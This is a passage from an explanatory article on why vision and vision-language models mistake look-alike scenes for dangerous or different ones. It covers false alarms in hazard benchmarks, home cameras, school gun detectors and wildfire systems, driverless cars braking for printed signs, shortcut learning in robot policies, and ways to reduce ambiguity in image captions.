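| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% / 27% | 88% / 19% | 96% / 36% |
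| GPT-4.1 | 95% / 43% | 90% / 23% | 97% / 40% |
| Mistral Large | 94% / 58% | 80% / 23% | 97% / 50% |
| Ministral 3B | 94% / 63% | 79% / 26% | 98% / 63% |

Worked examples reduced false alarms for every model in the table. They also lowered recall by about 15 points for two of the models, but by only one point for Gemini 3 Flash.

Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake odd scenes for dangerous ones. This is plausible, but the published scores don't show it because they don't separate false alarms on odd scenes from those on ordinary scenes. The labels also come from a few people without safety training, who dropped any picture they couldn't agree on, so the most ambiguous scenes are missing.

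The team then ran its own prompts on VERI, counting "odd but harmless" answers as safe. The models were significantly more accurate with the plain instructions than with VERI's original question. Some of the overreaction may have come from forcing every unusual scene into one of two categories. But the new instructions also defined a hazard, so the extra category may not account for all of the improvement. Prompts with worked examples, which had helped with the team's own pictures, did badly on VERI.

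In another experiment, the models received a paragraph-long caption in place of each picture. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the captions without being told their purpose, and the researchers checked them for accuracy. Most models did somewhat worse with captions than with pictures. With worked examples, GPT-4.1's recall for hazards fell from 90% to 82% at the same precision. Even a long, accurate caption can omit what makes a scene dangerous if its writer wasn't asked about danger.

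### Newer models and faint smoke

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or before. Newer ones made the opposite kind of error on a narrower task. *AI4Fire* (2026) includes 112 camera frames with wildfire smoke and 112 without, from 17 fires between January and September 2026. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, found only 51% to 64% of the smoke frames, but raised false alarms on at most 2.4% of the clear ones.

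The researchers then added a reference frame for comparison. Each model found 4 to 21 more of the smoke frames and still found all those it had found before, which brought recall to between 55% and 74%. The highest false positive rate rose to 6.0%. The reference frame supplies context that the picture itself lacks, since a pale patch on a hillside is stronger evidence of smoke if it was absent before.

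*SmokeBench* (2025) found that earlier models could detect large plumes but were unreliable on small ones, and that plume size mattered more than contrast with the background. VERI's scenes are usually built around something alarming, whereas early smoke may be a faint smudge in a wide landscape. The clear frames in AI4Fire are also not matched look-alikes, so the low false positive rates don't show that the newest models would do better on VERI.

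### One fire in 100,000 clips

Half of VERI's pictures show emergencies. A home camera might record one real fire in 100,000 clips, or none in its lifetime. At that frequency, each fire comes with 99,999 harmless clips, and

false alarms per fire caught = 99,999 × false positive rate / recall

The table assumes the detector catches every fire. A detector that caught only half would raise twice as many false alarms for each fire it caught. The last column is for a camera that records 100 clips a day.

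| False positive rate | False alarms per real fire | Chance that an alarm is real | False alarms from one camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (GPT-4o on VERI) | 54,000 | 0.002% | 54 a day |
| 31% (lowest on VERI) | 31,000 | 0.003% | 31 a day |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 1 every 10 days |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% | 1 every 100 days |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% | 1 every 1,000 days |

The first two rows exaggerate the problem, because the VERI rates apply to scenes chosen because they resemble emergencies, while most clips show an empty driveway or a passing cat. But even if only one clip in 1,000 showed a look-alike and GPT-4o never made a mistake on the others, it would still raise about 54 false alarms for each real fire.

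A test with a few hundred pictures can't show that a detector is good enough for this job. In AI4Fire, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL raised no false alarms on the 84 clear frames that counted towards the scores. A model with an actual false positive rate of 3.5% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 84 frames, yet it would raise 3,500 false alarms per fire. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless clips without a false alarm.

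High sensitivity may still be justified, because a missed fire can kill people, and Indukuri and colleagues write that false alarms are preferable to misses. But the number of false alarms worth accepting depends on what each one triggers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the alarm is worth having only if missing a fire is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to accept if a false alarm is a phone notification that someone dismisses in a few seconds, but much harder if every alarm sends a fire crew. Choi and colleagues put the cost of a mistaken call-out at $1,000 to $2,500, so a thousand of them would cost $1 million to $2.5 million.

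The calculation also assumes that people respond to the thousandth alarm as they did to the first. If they begin to ignore alarms, a more sensitive detector can cause them to miss more fires. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a bias towards warning in medical triage but want higher precision for home monitoring.

### Home cameras

In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima gave examples of mistakes by home cameras that send written descriptions of what they record. The owner of a Wyze camera in Houston received an alert at work that the neighbour's house was on fire. The "flames" were the brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. The owner said that the false fire alerts kept coming, and that a funnel-shaped reflection in the window had set off a tornado warning. In Florida, a Blink camera reported someone at a glass door after it recorded the reflection of the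 owner's niece.

The table above treats each clip as independent, which doesn't hold for repeated mistakes like the brake lights. A fixed camera films the same car and window every night, so one look-alike can cause many false alarms. This is bad for that household, but it makes the problem easier to fix, because the owner's correction applies to the next night too.

One customer's camera described a raccoon as a bear, but not all the errors exaggerated a danger. When another customer stood in front of a camera in a frightening clown mask, the alert mentioned only a person standing on the porch and looking around.

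These anecdotes don't provide an error rate. Wyze says its descriptions are usually accurate, and Ring, which like Blink belongs to Amazon, says its own may occasionally be imprecise. Wyze has more than 13 million users, and more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active, though Ring did not say how many customers use the AI descriptions. With this many users and devices, even a very low error rate would produce many such anecdotes.

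Both companies say they improve their models with customers' responses, but To Vima's report doesn't cover what the models were first trained on. Google is more open about which model it uses. According to its *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the general-purpose model Gemini describes what Nest cameras record, with phrases such as "dog barking and digging in garden". If other companies also use general models, web pictures and captions probably helped shape what these cameras report. Ambiguous captions could therefore plausibly have contributed to the error of reporting brake lights as a fire, but nobody has traced that error, or any like it, to training data.

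### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The student had a bag of crisps. The school district uses software from Omnilert to search its camera footage for guns, and shortly after 7 p.m. the software flagged the student.

Several people looked at the image before the police came. According to the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, and Omnilert's own monitoring team approved it. The Baltimore Banner published the school officials' timeline of what followed:

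- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert to the district.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** District safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** Police arrived.

At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the complaint.

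The principal told state investigators that the cancellation had gone unnoticed until after the police had cleared the grounds. The investigators found that anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. A second human check had caught the software's mistake within two minutes, and the harm came because the result was not passed on.

Accounts of what set off the alert differ. Omnilert said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The student told reporters that it was "two hands and one finger out", according to The Independent's *Cops swarm and handcuff a student*. If the inspector general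 is right, the software may have learned to treat a certain grip as evidence of a gun, a shortcut much like those that models learn from backgrounds.

The four students are Black, and the inspector general also examined complaints that the system was biased. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the system detects objects and does not use race. The student's family disputes the finding. A system that does not use race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and only a comparison of error rates would show whether this one does.

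The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. These are not quite the same, because an alert about a police officer's own gun, for example, would be correct but need no call.

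The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The district has about 9,500 cameras, so each one would raise a false alert about once every two years. If the software checked just one image per camera per second, it would check 821 million images a day and make a mistake on about one in 68 million. Successive images from one camera are far from independent, but the error rate is still tiny. Nearly all the alerts can be false despite this, because visible guns in schools are even rarer than false alerts.

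The students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. The students want damages and an order that stops the district from using the system until it improves its training and procedures. The court has not yet ruled. Omnilert apologised to the students and said that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Over-warning about fires is defended in the same way, but here a false alarm brought armed police to four teenagers even though staff had already cancelled it.

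### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a system from another company, ZeroEyes, led to a lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida when it flagged a student's clarinet as a suspected weapon. According to a police report described in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), the student was holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle and wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day. The district's superintendent said the system had worked as intended.

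The military clothing made the mistake more likely, since someone dressed that way is more likely to be carrying a rifle than someone in a school band shirt. The information that would have corrected it was in the school's calendar, outside the frame. ZeroEyes says that a trained analyst verifies every alert, so a person probably made the same mistake as the software. A reviewer who sees only the image can easily be fooled by the same look-alike, so a second check helps most when the reviewer knows something the image doesn't show.

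It is harder to find out how often these systems miss a real gun, because there are so few cases. In January 2025, a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert's software was running but did not detect the gun. The company says the gun was not in view of the cameras the software was monitoring. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that there is little or no evidence that these systems have prevented a school shooting.

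### What gun detectors learn from

No published work links either mistake to web captions. A gun detector of this kind typically learns from images in which people have marked each gun's position, so it can train without captions.

ZeroEyes began with pictures from the web. In Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System* (2023), co-founder Tim Sulzer says the company soon found it needed data from the places where the system would operate. It built a studio with hundreds of cameras, filmed employees carrying guns in front of a green screen, and placed them in views from customers' cameras, producing hundreds of thousands of images. By Sulzer's account, the problem was that web pictures differed from security footage, a distribution shift unrelated to the pictures' accompanying text.

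Omnilert's *Organic AI Training Wins Everyday Over Synthetic and Hybrid Approaches* rejects green screens because they don't reproduce real shadows and reflections. The company says it trains on video from thousands of real security cameras, showing both weapons and everyday objects. In a presentation, Omnilert (2024) said it gives equal attention to objects the software should learn to ignore.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't inspect the data. The networks may also have started from general image models, which neither company discusses here. But if the descriptions are accurate, software can mistake a bag of crisps for a gun even after its makers have replaced web captions with hand-marked video and deliberately included harmless objects. Better captions alone would not have prevented that kind of error.

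### Wildfire smoke

Wildfire camera operators publish the number of fires they find more readily than their false alarm rates. ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,200 cameras, detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them, according to KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026). The company Pano AI reported 725 wildfires in the United States that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026). Neither article includes a false alarm rate.

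Microsoft says ALERTCalifornia's system processes more than 7 million images a day. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it would flag about 70 harmless images every day. The system also compares views from different cameras before it sends an alert, which should remove some of these false alarms.

Government Technology reports that the California software can't always tell smoke from dust storms or clouds, and that its makers had to teach it not to report steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County. In its early days, Pano's software once mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke. The steam is the easier case because the vents stay in the same place, so their location is enough to identify the plume, while a snow blower can turn up anywhere.

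Pano has a person review every alert before it goes out, and ALERTCalifornia's founder, Neal Driscoll, also credits human review with keeping false positives low. This review takes staff time, and it means fire services see only the alerts that pass, which are weak evidence of how often the software itself is wrong. In the first month or so after installing two cameras, the fire service in Jackson, Wyoming, received one alert, for a real grass fire, according to Wyoming Public Media's *AI wildfire detection cameras in Jackson act as modern fire towers* (2026). That is encouraging, but one alert is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

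Web captions are again an unlikely cause of the mistakes. ALERTCalifornia says its model was trained on the network's own recordings to tell smoke from other particles in the air.

Ambiguity can also come from labels. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), researchers set the thresholds of two small detectors, aiming to catch 95% of pictures that contain fire or smoke. The detectors caught more than 99% of pictures with both fire and smoke, but only 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone, although faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. The false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm lamp on a bedroom wall. Others were small spots near the horizon, and the researchers could not tell whether some of these were unlabelled smoke.

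One picture the detectors missed shows a large white plume, labeled as smoke in the dataset, from a power plant's cooling towers. If the plume is steam, a detector that ignores it is right, but the test counts this as a missed fire. The researchers conclude that no threshold can recover such pictures, which is why very strict detection targets lead to many false alarms.

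## Cars and robots

When a home camera raises a false alarm, a person can check the picture before acting, but a car that mistakes a poster for a pedestrian brakes at once, and the driver behind has to react. However, cars and robots can drive closer, wait or touch something to gather evidence that a single photograph lacks.

Suppose a car's camera shows a person in front of a bus. The person may be standing 20 metres away with the bus 5 metres behind, or may be printed life-size on the side of a bus 20 metres away. One photograph cannot distinguish these scenes, but a second taken from closer can, because an object's size in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance. After the car has driven 5 metres closer, a real person looks 20/15 = 1.33 times as large and the bus behind looks 25/20 = 1.25 times as large. If the person is printed on the bus, both look 1.33 times as large.

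At 50 km/h the car covers those 5 metres in 0.36 seconds. If it then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 13.8 metres to stop, so it can wait to identify what is ahead and still stop within the remaining 15. At 60 km/h it needs almost 20 metres to stop, so it has to brake before it can identify what is ahead.

Some scenes stay ambiguous even with movement. A reflection in a flat window shifts and grows just as a real person behind the glass would. Steam takes up real space, so it also shifts and grows as a solid object would, although a car can drive through it.

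Waiting can also provide evidence, but other people react to the wait. The University of Copenhagen (2023) describes a video in which a family at the kerb waved a driverless car on. The car stopped beside them for 11 seconds, then moved off just as they began to cross, and they jumped back.

### Pictures of people and stop signs

The bus example resembles a real incident. A driverless car on a London street braked hard for actors pictured in a bus advertisement, according to Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* credits the story to The Telegraph and does not name a company. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline, but its only named source is John McDermid, a government adviser on autonomous vehicles. The advertisement was for a 2015 film, so the incident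 may have happened long before the reports appeared in 2026.

A real stop sign is harder to tell from a picture of one than a real person is from a picture of a person. The sign is also a flat printed surface, so measuring depth doesn't separate the two. They differ in context, meaning where the sign is and who put it there.

Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla that kept braking at the same place on an open road. A billboard there reminding drivers to stop for school buses included a picture of a stop sign. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) describes a Tesla that stopped for a restaurant's logo in 2020.

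In 2024, several Waymo robotaxis stopped when Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a stop sign on it at the roadside. CarExpert's *how a t shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that a car drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers argued that the cars had stopped for a pedestrian, but the sign is the better explanation if Carr stood in the same place when he hid the shirt.

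A rule to ignore stop signs on unusual surfaces would create a new danger, because American school buses carry a stop sign on a folding arm. On 6 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into many reports that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Waymo had already filed a recall in December 2025. Nothing in the notice indicates that a filter for printed signs caused this, but it shows how dangerous ignoring a real stop sign could be.

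A picture can also hide an obstacle. In a 2025 video by the engineer Mark Rober, a Tesla drove at 40 miles per hour into a wall painted to look like a road, according to the forum post *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road*. The wall was built for the stunt, so the video provides little evidence of how often such crashes happen.

### What investigators have found

Most official investigations concern other errors, but they show that misreading the road can lead to crashes. Hyundai recalled cars in 2026 because their front-camera software could make them brake too early. Consumer Reports counts 376 reports by late April, including four in which another vehicle hit the braking car from behind. NHTSA has 347 reports of false emergency braking in Daimler trucks, including 24 crashes, and has moved that case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation.

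A larger case concerns camera images too degraded to show what is ahead. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers 3.2 million Teslas and nine incidents in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA found that the driving software, FSD, did not detect the loss of visibility or warn the driver until immediately before the crashes. In further crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A later Tesla update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

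No caption could have corrected these errors, because the information is missing from the picture when glare covers the vehicle ahead. The safe response is to recognise this and slow down.

Waymo's recent problems involve things that look ordinary but mean something else. On 6 November 2026, police in California held back traffic to clear debris from a freeway. A Waymo car tried to drive around the stopped vehicles until officers blocked the gap with their patrol cars (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California banned the company's cars from freeways that month, and on 20 November Waymo issued a recall over closed lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

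Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) suggests that such mistakes happen because driving systems sort what they detect into broad classes such as car and pedestrian. They treat someone marching in a demonstration like someone running for a bus. A system could therefore identify every patrol car correctly and still miss that together the cars mean "stay back".

### Where driving systems get their training

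None of these accounts links a mistake to web captions, and many driving systems may never have been trained on any. Developers train these systems mainly on recordings from their own cars, often with distances measured by lidar (a laser scanner) or radar. The recordings also include what happened next, so if a human driver passes a billboard with a stop sign on it and doesn't stop, the recording shows that the sign did not apply.

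*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras. That description concerns the system's sensors and doesn't show whether Tesla trained it on web images.

Waymo built EMMA, a research model it published in 2024, on Google's vision-language model Gemini. EMMA takes camera pictures and writes the car's planned path as text, much as Gemini would answer a question. The published version uses neither lidar nor radar. EMMA starts with whatever Gemini learned from web pictures, although further training on driving may correct some of it. A company can also combine models with and without web training in one car, so knowing who made the car isn't enough to tell whether web data contributed to a given mistake.

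### From web pages to a robot's hand

The link is easier to follow for robots, because researchers publish many of the models. A robot might have to pick up a mug from a table where a placemat has a picture of a mug on it.

1. Web pairs train the vision encoder. "A mug on a table" fits the real mug and the printed one, so this caption gives the encoder no reason to separate them.
2. Developers connect the encoder to a language model and train the two on captions, questions and answers. A question such as "Could you lift this?" would require the distinction, but few questions may do so.
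3. Robot recordings teach the model to move. Each one combines camera pictures and an instruction with the movements of a successful demonstration. If no table in the recordings has a printed mug on it, the movements don't teach the difference either.
4. Users often train the model again on a small number of demonstrations from their own robot and room.
5. In use, the model outputs a short series of movements, receives new pictures and continues. A hand that closes on a placemat meets no mug, but a model that has only seen successful demonstrations may not have learned what to do next.

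The third and fourth steps can also add new errors, and most of the experimental evidence concerns these.

### When the camera angle gives away the task

The Open X-Embodiment (OXE) collection has more than a million robot recordings, which many laboratories made separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 of its parts and found that each had much less visual variety than common web picture datasets, and that the parts hardly overlapped. A laboratory tends to film its own few tasks in its own room, so a model can infer the task from the room.

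When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, three models trained on OXE all picked up a can of cola instead. The cola task occurs only in a different laboratory's recordings.

Xing and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Suppose two laboratories contribute equally but share no tasks and no camera positions. The mutual information between task and camera position, as a share of their average entropy, is

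share = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum of four entropies, in bits, which measure the variety of tasks and of camera positions in each laboratory. With one task and one position each, C is 0 and the share is 1, so the camera position fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions each, C is 8 and the share falls to one third. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the camera position always identifies the laboratory that made the recording. More variety therefore lowers the share, but only overlap between the laboratories removes the mutual information.

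To test the theory, the team trained models on simulated tasks in which one range of camera angles always went with one set of object positions, and another range with another set. They then tested the models with the pairings swapped. With little variety or widely separated camera angles, the models failed every swapped test. More variety within each set, or less distance between the sets, usually led to some successes. But variety hurt when each task had its own angle. Going from two viewpoints to ten in this way reduced one model's success rate to zero.

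They also trained π0, which is built on a web-pretrained vision-language model, to control a real robot arm. They filmed all the demonstrations of one instruction with one camera and all those of another instruction with a second camera. They then tested each instruction with the other camera, and people rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot followed the camera angle instead of the instruction. The table shows the results.

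| Training data | Reliance on the camera angle | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction filmed by one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |

Both additions also gave the model more training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. But the cause of the original failure is clear, because the team created the link between camera and task in the robot recordings. Diffusion Policy, one of the models tested in simulation, learned the same kind of shortcut even though it receives no language and the team trained it from scratch. So this failure can occur without web captions, and π0's web pretraining did not prevent it.

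### Moving the soup, removing the dressing

Many teams report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes LIBERO's four task groups, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal, or all three in longer tasks. *APT* (2026) notes that the tests use the same tasks, objects and style of instruction as the training, so a model can score well by repeating what it has memorised.

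Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the tests at a time and ran ten models. These are the success rates of four of them, in per cent:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera moved | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm starts in another position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
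| Different background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Objects moved or added | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Backgrounds, which mislead CLIP on animals, hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, but changes in position did. Several models also performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target was in a different place.

To test whether OpenVLA-OFT's high score with reworded instructions reflected good language understanding, Fei and colleagues removed the instructions. The model still did about as well on the tasks that vary the objects, and clearly worse only on the long ones. They then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero, because the model tended to fetch the soup anyway.

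In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scene instead. When they swapped a bottle of salad dressing for a can of soup, the robot took the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot's hand closed on empty air where the bottle had been. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the robot's movement. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while the newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4.

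These robots rely on their cameras rather than repeating movements blindly. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, the success rate fell to almost zero. The models appear to recognise a familiar scene and then perform the movement associated with it. For such a model, a table with the bottle and the same table without it are a look-alike pair, even though the difference is easy to see and the instruction names the bottle.

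The evidence again points to the robot data. In LIBERO's training demonstrations, an object's position predicts the right movement almost perfectly, and neither team varied the web data. Fei and colleagues even credit the robustness of π0 and π0-fast to more varied training, including training alongside web data. Their table only partly supports this, since π0 nearly always failed when the arm started in a different position. A second camera on the robot's wrist more clearly explains some of the differences. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

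Newer models do somewhat better. OpenVLA-OFT averaged about 73% over the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 78.4% over all its tests, falling from 90.5% at the easiest level to 56.3% at the hardest. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model succeeded in 96.75% of the ordinary LIBERO tests and, without extra training, 80.03% of the altered ones. *RoboSeed* warns that this gap does not establish a cause. A model could also score high while ignoring the instruction because, as *APT* notes, LIBERO-Plus never changes the task itself.

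### Hazards on a laboratory bench

A robot can also fail because it doesn't recognise that a scene is dangerous. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such failures come from the picture or from the reasoning about it.

GPT-5 turned each written laboratory scenario into a *scene graph*, a list of the main objects, their states and how they relate (for example, a bottle stored near a burner). An image generator then made pictures from these lists. After checks by people and by Gemini 3 Pro, 1,207 examples from 362 scenarios remained, 37.4% of them hazardous.

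Seven models judged each scene from the picture, from the scene graph, or from both. The table gives results for five of them. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Picture only | Scene graph only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
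| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With pictures alone, the last two models scored only a little above 0.54, the score for calling every scene hazardous. These scene graphs did not label any object as flammable or otherwise risky, but the models could work out the danger from the objects' states and positions. Most of the difficulty was therefore in getting the relevant facts out of a picture, rather than in knowing what is dangerous. Adding the picture to the scene graph lowered every score in the table.

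The gap probably overstates how badly the models see. The scene graph lists only the objects that matter, whereas a model given a picture has to find them itself. GPT-5 also produced both the graphs and the hazard labels from the same text, while the pictures may have lost some of its details. Gemini 3 Pro decided which pictures were accurate enough to keep, but it agreed with people on only 63.2% of a sample. It was also one of the models tested, so it may have kept the pictures that it could interpret.

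By contrast, most models did no better with the captions in *Hazard or Anomaly?* than with the pictures. The writer of the captions did not know what they were for, whereas the laboratory scene graphs came from descriptions of safety problems.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained small models to write a scene graph from the picture before judging it, and to concentrate on the relevant part. The F1 of Qwen3.5-2B rose from 0.35 to 0.81 on new scenarios. Although the training used only generated pictures, the model also improved in a very small test on 21 real photographs, where it found 7 of 13 hazards, up from 1, without any false alarms.

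### Testing the causal chain

Ambiguous web captions can cause a physical failure in a car or robot only if the encoder keeps the ambiguity, later training doesn't remove it, and the missing distinction causes the machine's error.

Kamath and colleagues' estimates of what alt text omits are direct evidence that the web data are ambiguous, but nobody has counted the look-alike pairs.

Tong and colleagues' CLIP-blind pairs show directly that the CLIP encoder confuses some pictures, but they don't show that captions are the cause. Lin, He and colleagues varied the web image-caption pairs, but only to study words printed in pictures. This confusion may also affect robots less than these tests suggest, because their models usually use patch embeddings, and OpenVLA has a second encoder.

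Later training does not always leave the ambiguity in place. The small laboratory models improved greatly with suitable examples, as did the video model that learned to judge speed. The ambiguity is more likely to remain in robots, because their recordings cover a narrow range of situations and may never require the missing distinction. The ScaleVLA results are consistent with this, since the choice of vision-language model mattered most in altered scenes, but they don't isolate the effect of web data.

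None of the published experiments or investigations cited here directly shows that a car or robot failed because web captions lost a distinction. Where researchers have identified the cause of a robot's shortcut, as with π0 and the two cameras, the cause was in the robot recordings. The driving cases have several possible explanations, including poor visibility and rules that no picture shows.

Researchers could directly test whether ambiguous captions lead robots to reach for printed mugs. They could train two copies of a vision-language model on the same pictures, one with the original alt text and one with captions that state which mugs are real and which are printed. They would then give both copies identical robot training and count how often each reaches for a printed mug. If the copy with the clearer captions did so less often, the captions would be the cause. Repeating the test after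 adding demonstrations with printed placemats would show whether ordinary robot training can remove the difference.

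## Ways to reduce the ambiguity

The remedy depends on the grade of ambiguity. If the ambiguity is subtle, a better caption can include the detail that settles what the image shows. If it is context-dependent, resolving it requires outside information, such as a news article or a second sensor. If it is unresolvable, a model can only respond that the answer can't be determined.

| Remedy | Subtle | Context-dependent | Unresolvable |
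|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by source | Deletes some pairs | Deletes some pairs | Deletes some pairs |
| Recaptioning | Can name the detail | No help | No help |
| Contrast pairs | Can teach the detail | No help | No help |
| Page text, date and place | Can name the event | Can settle the event | No help |
| More frames, sensors or viewpoints | Can make the detail clearer | Can settle the event | No help |
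| Abstaining or asking | Can catch some errors | Can lead to a request for context | Gives the right answer |

### Filtering out suspect sources

Filters remove ambiguous pairs without clarifying them. The simplest filter is a list of web domains to exclude, like the one for MONET. Aubin and colleagues used theirs to reduce the number of pictures from providers that restrict reuse, so it does not identify which pictures are ambiguous. A list of domains also misses stock photographs on customers' own websites.

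Looking up a domain takes almost no computing time, but the stage that included this list took about 14% of the project's 175,000 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time, presumably because it also searched the pictures for watermarks.

The greater drawback of deleting staged pictures is lost coverage. Photographers are rarely present when someone chokes in a restaurant, so most pictures of it on the web may be staged. Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of examples. If every tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points, deleting half of the pictures of a rare event lowers accuracy by about three points, and deleting 90% lowers it by ten. The loss would be smaller if the deleted pictures were misleading.

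Dataset builders could instead keep these pictures and add the word "staged" to their captions. But image banks also sell photographs of real events, so the domain alone doesn't show which captions need the word.

Filtering by CLIP score is likely to be least reliable on look-alike pairs. *SafetyPairs* found that LLaVA-1.5 misjudged nearly identical pictures more often when its CLIP encoder gave them more similar embeddings. Raising the filter's cut-off cannot separate pictures that the encoder does not distinguish.

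### Adding visible detail to captions

Recaptioning can help when the detail that would resolve the ambiguity is visible but missing from the alt text. *VeCLIP* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early large-scale example. The researchers first had a vision-language model describe each picture in fewer than 20 words without seeing the alt text. A language model then merged this description with the alt text. For a photograph with the alt text "112 Lafayette Dr.", the merged caption kept the address and described a house with a white roof and a front porch.

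When a language model reworded the alt text alone, it produced "112 Lafayette Drive", because it couldn't see the picture and so couldn't add visual details. During training, the team chose at random between the original alt text and the merged caption. With 12 million pictures, this improved CLIP's ability to match pictures with their captions by up to 25.2% on two standard collections, though those tests don't focus on look-alike events.

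Merging can also lose context. One picture had alt text about a million Australian households in mortgage stress, and the merged caption described a sign advertising a house for sale. The new caption fits the picture better but no longer explains why the picture was on the page.

Newer collections have much longer captions, but the added detail may not all be true. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) examined several of these collections, including about 490 million new captions of their own. They took the first 64 words of each caption in a sample and used a model to split them into separate claims, such as "the car is red". A Qwen model and a Gemma model then separately checked each claim against the picture. The table shows results for 4,494 pictures from Conceptual 12M, a web collection.

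| Captions | Claims in the first 64 words | Unsupported, by Qwen's check | Unsupported, by Gemma's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues' own | 15.2 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Same model, told only to describe in detail | 11.3 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| PixelProse | 12.6 | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10.8 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
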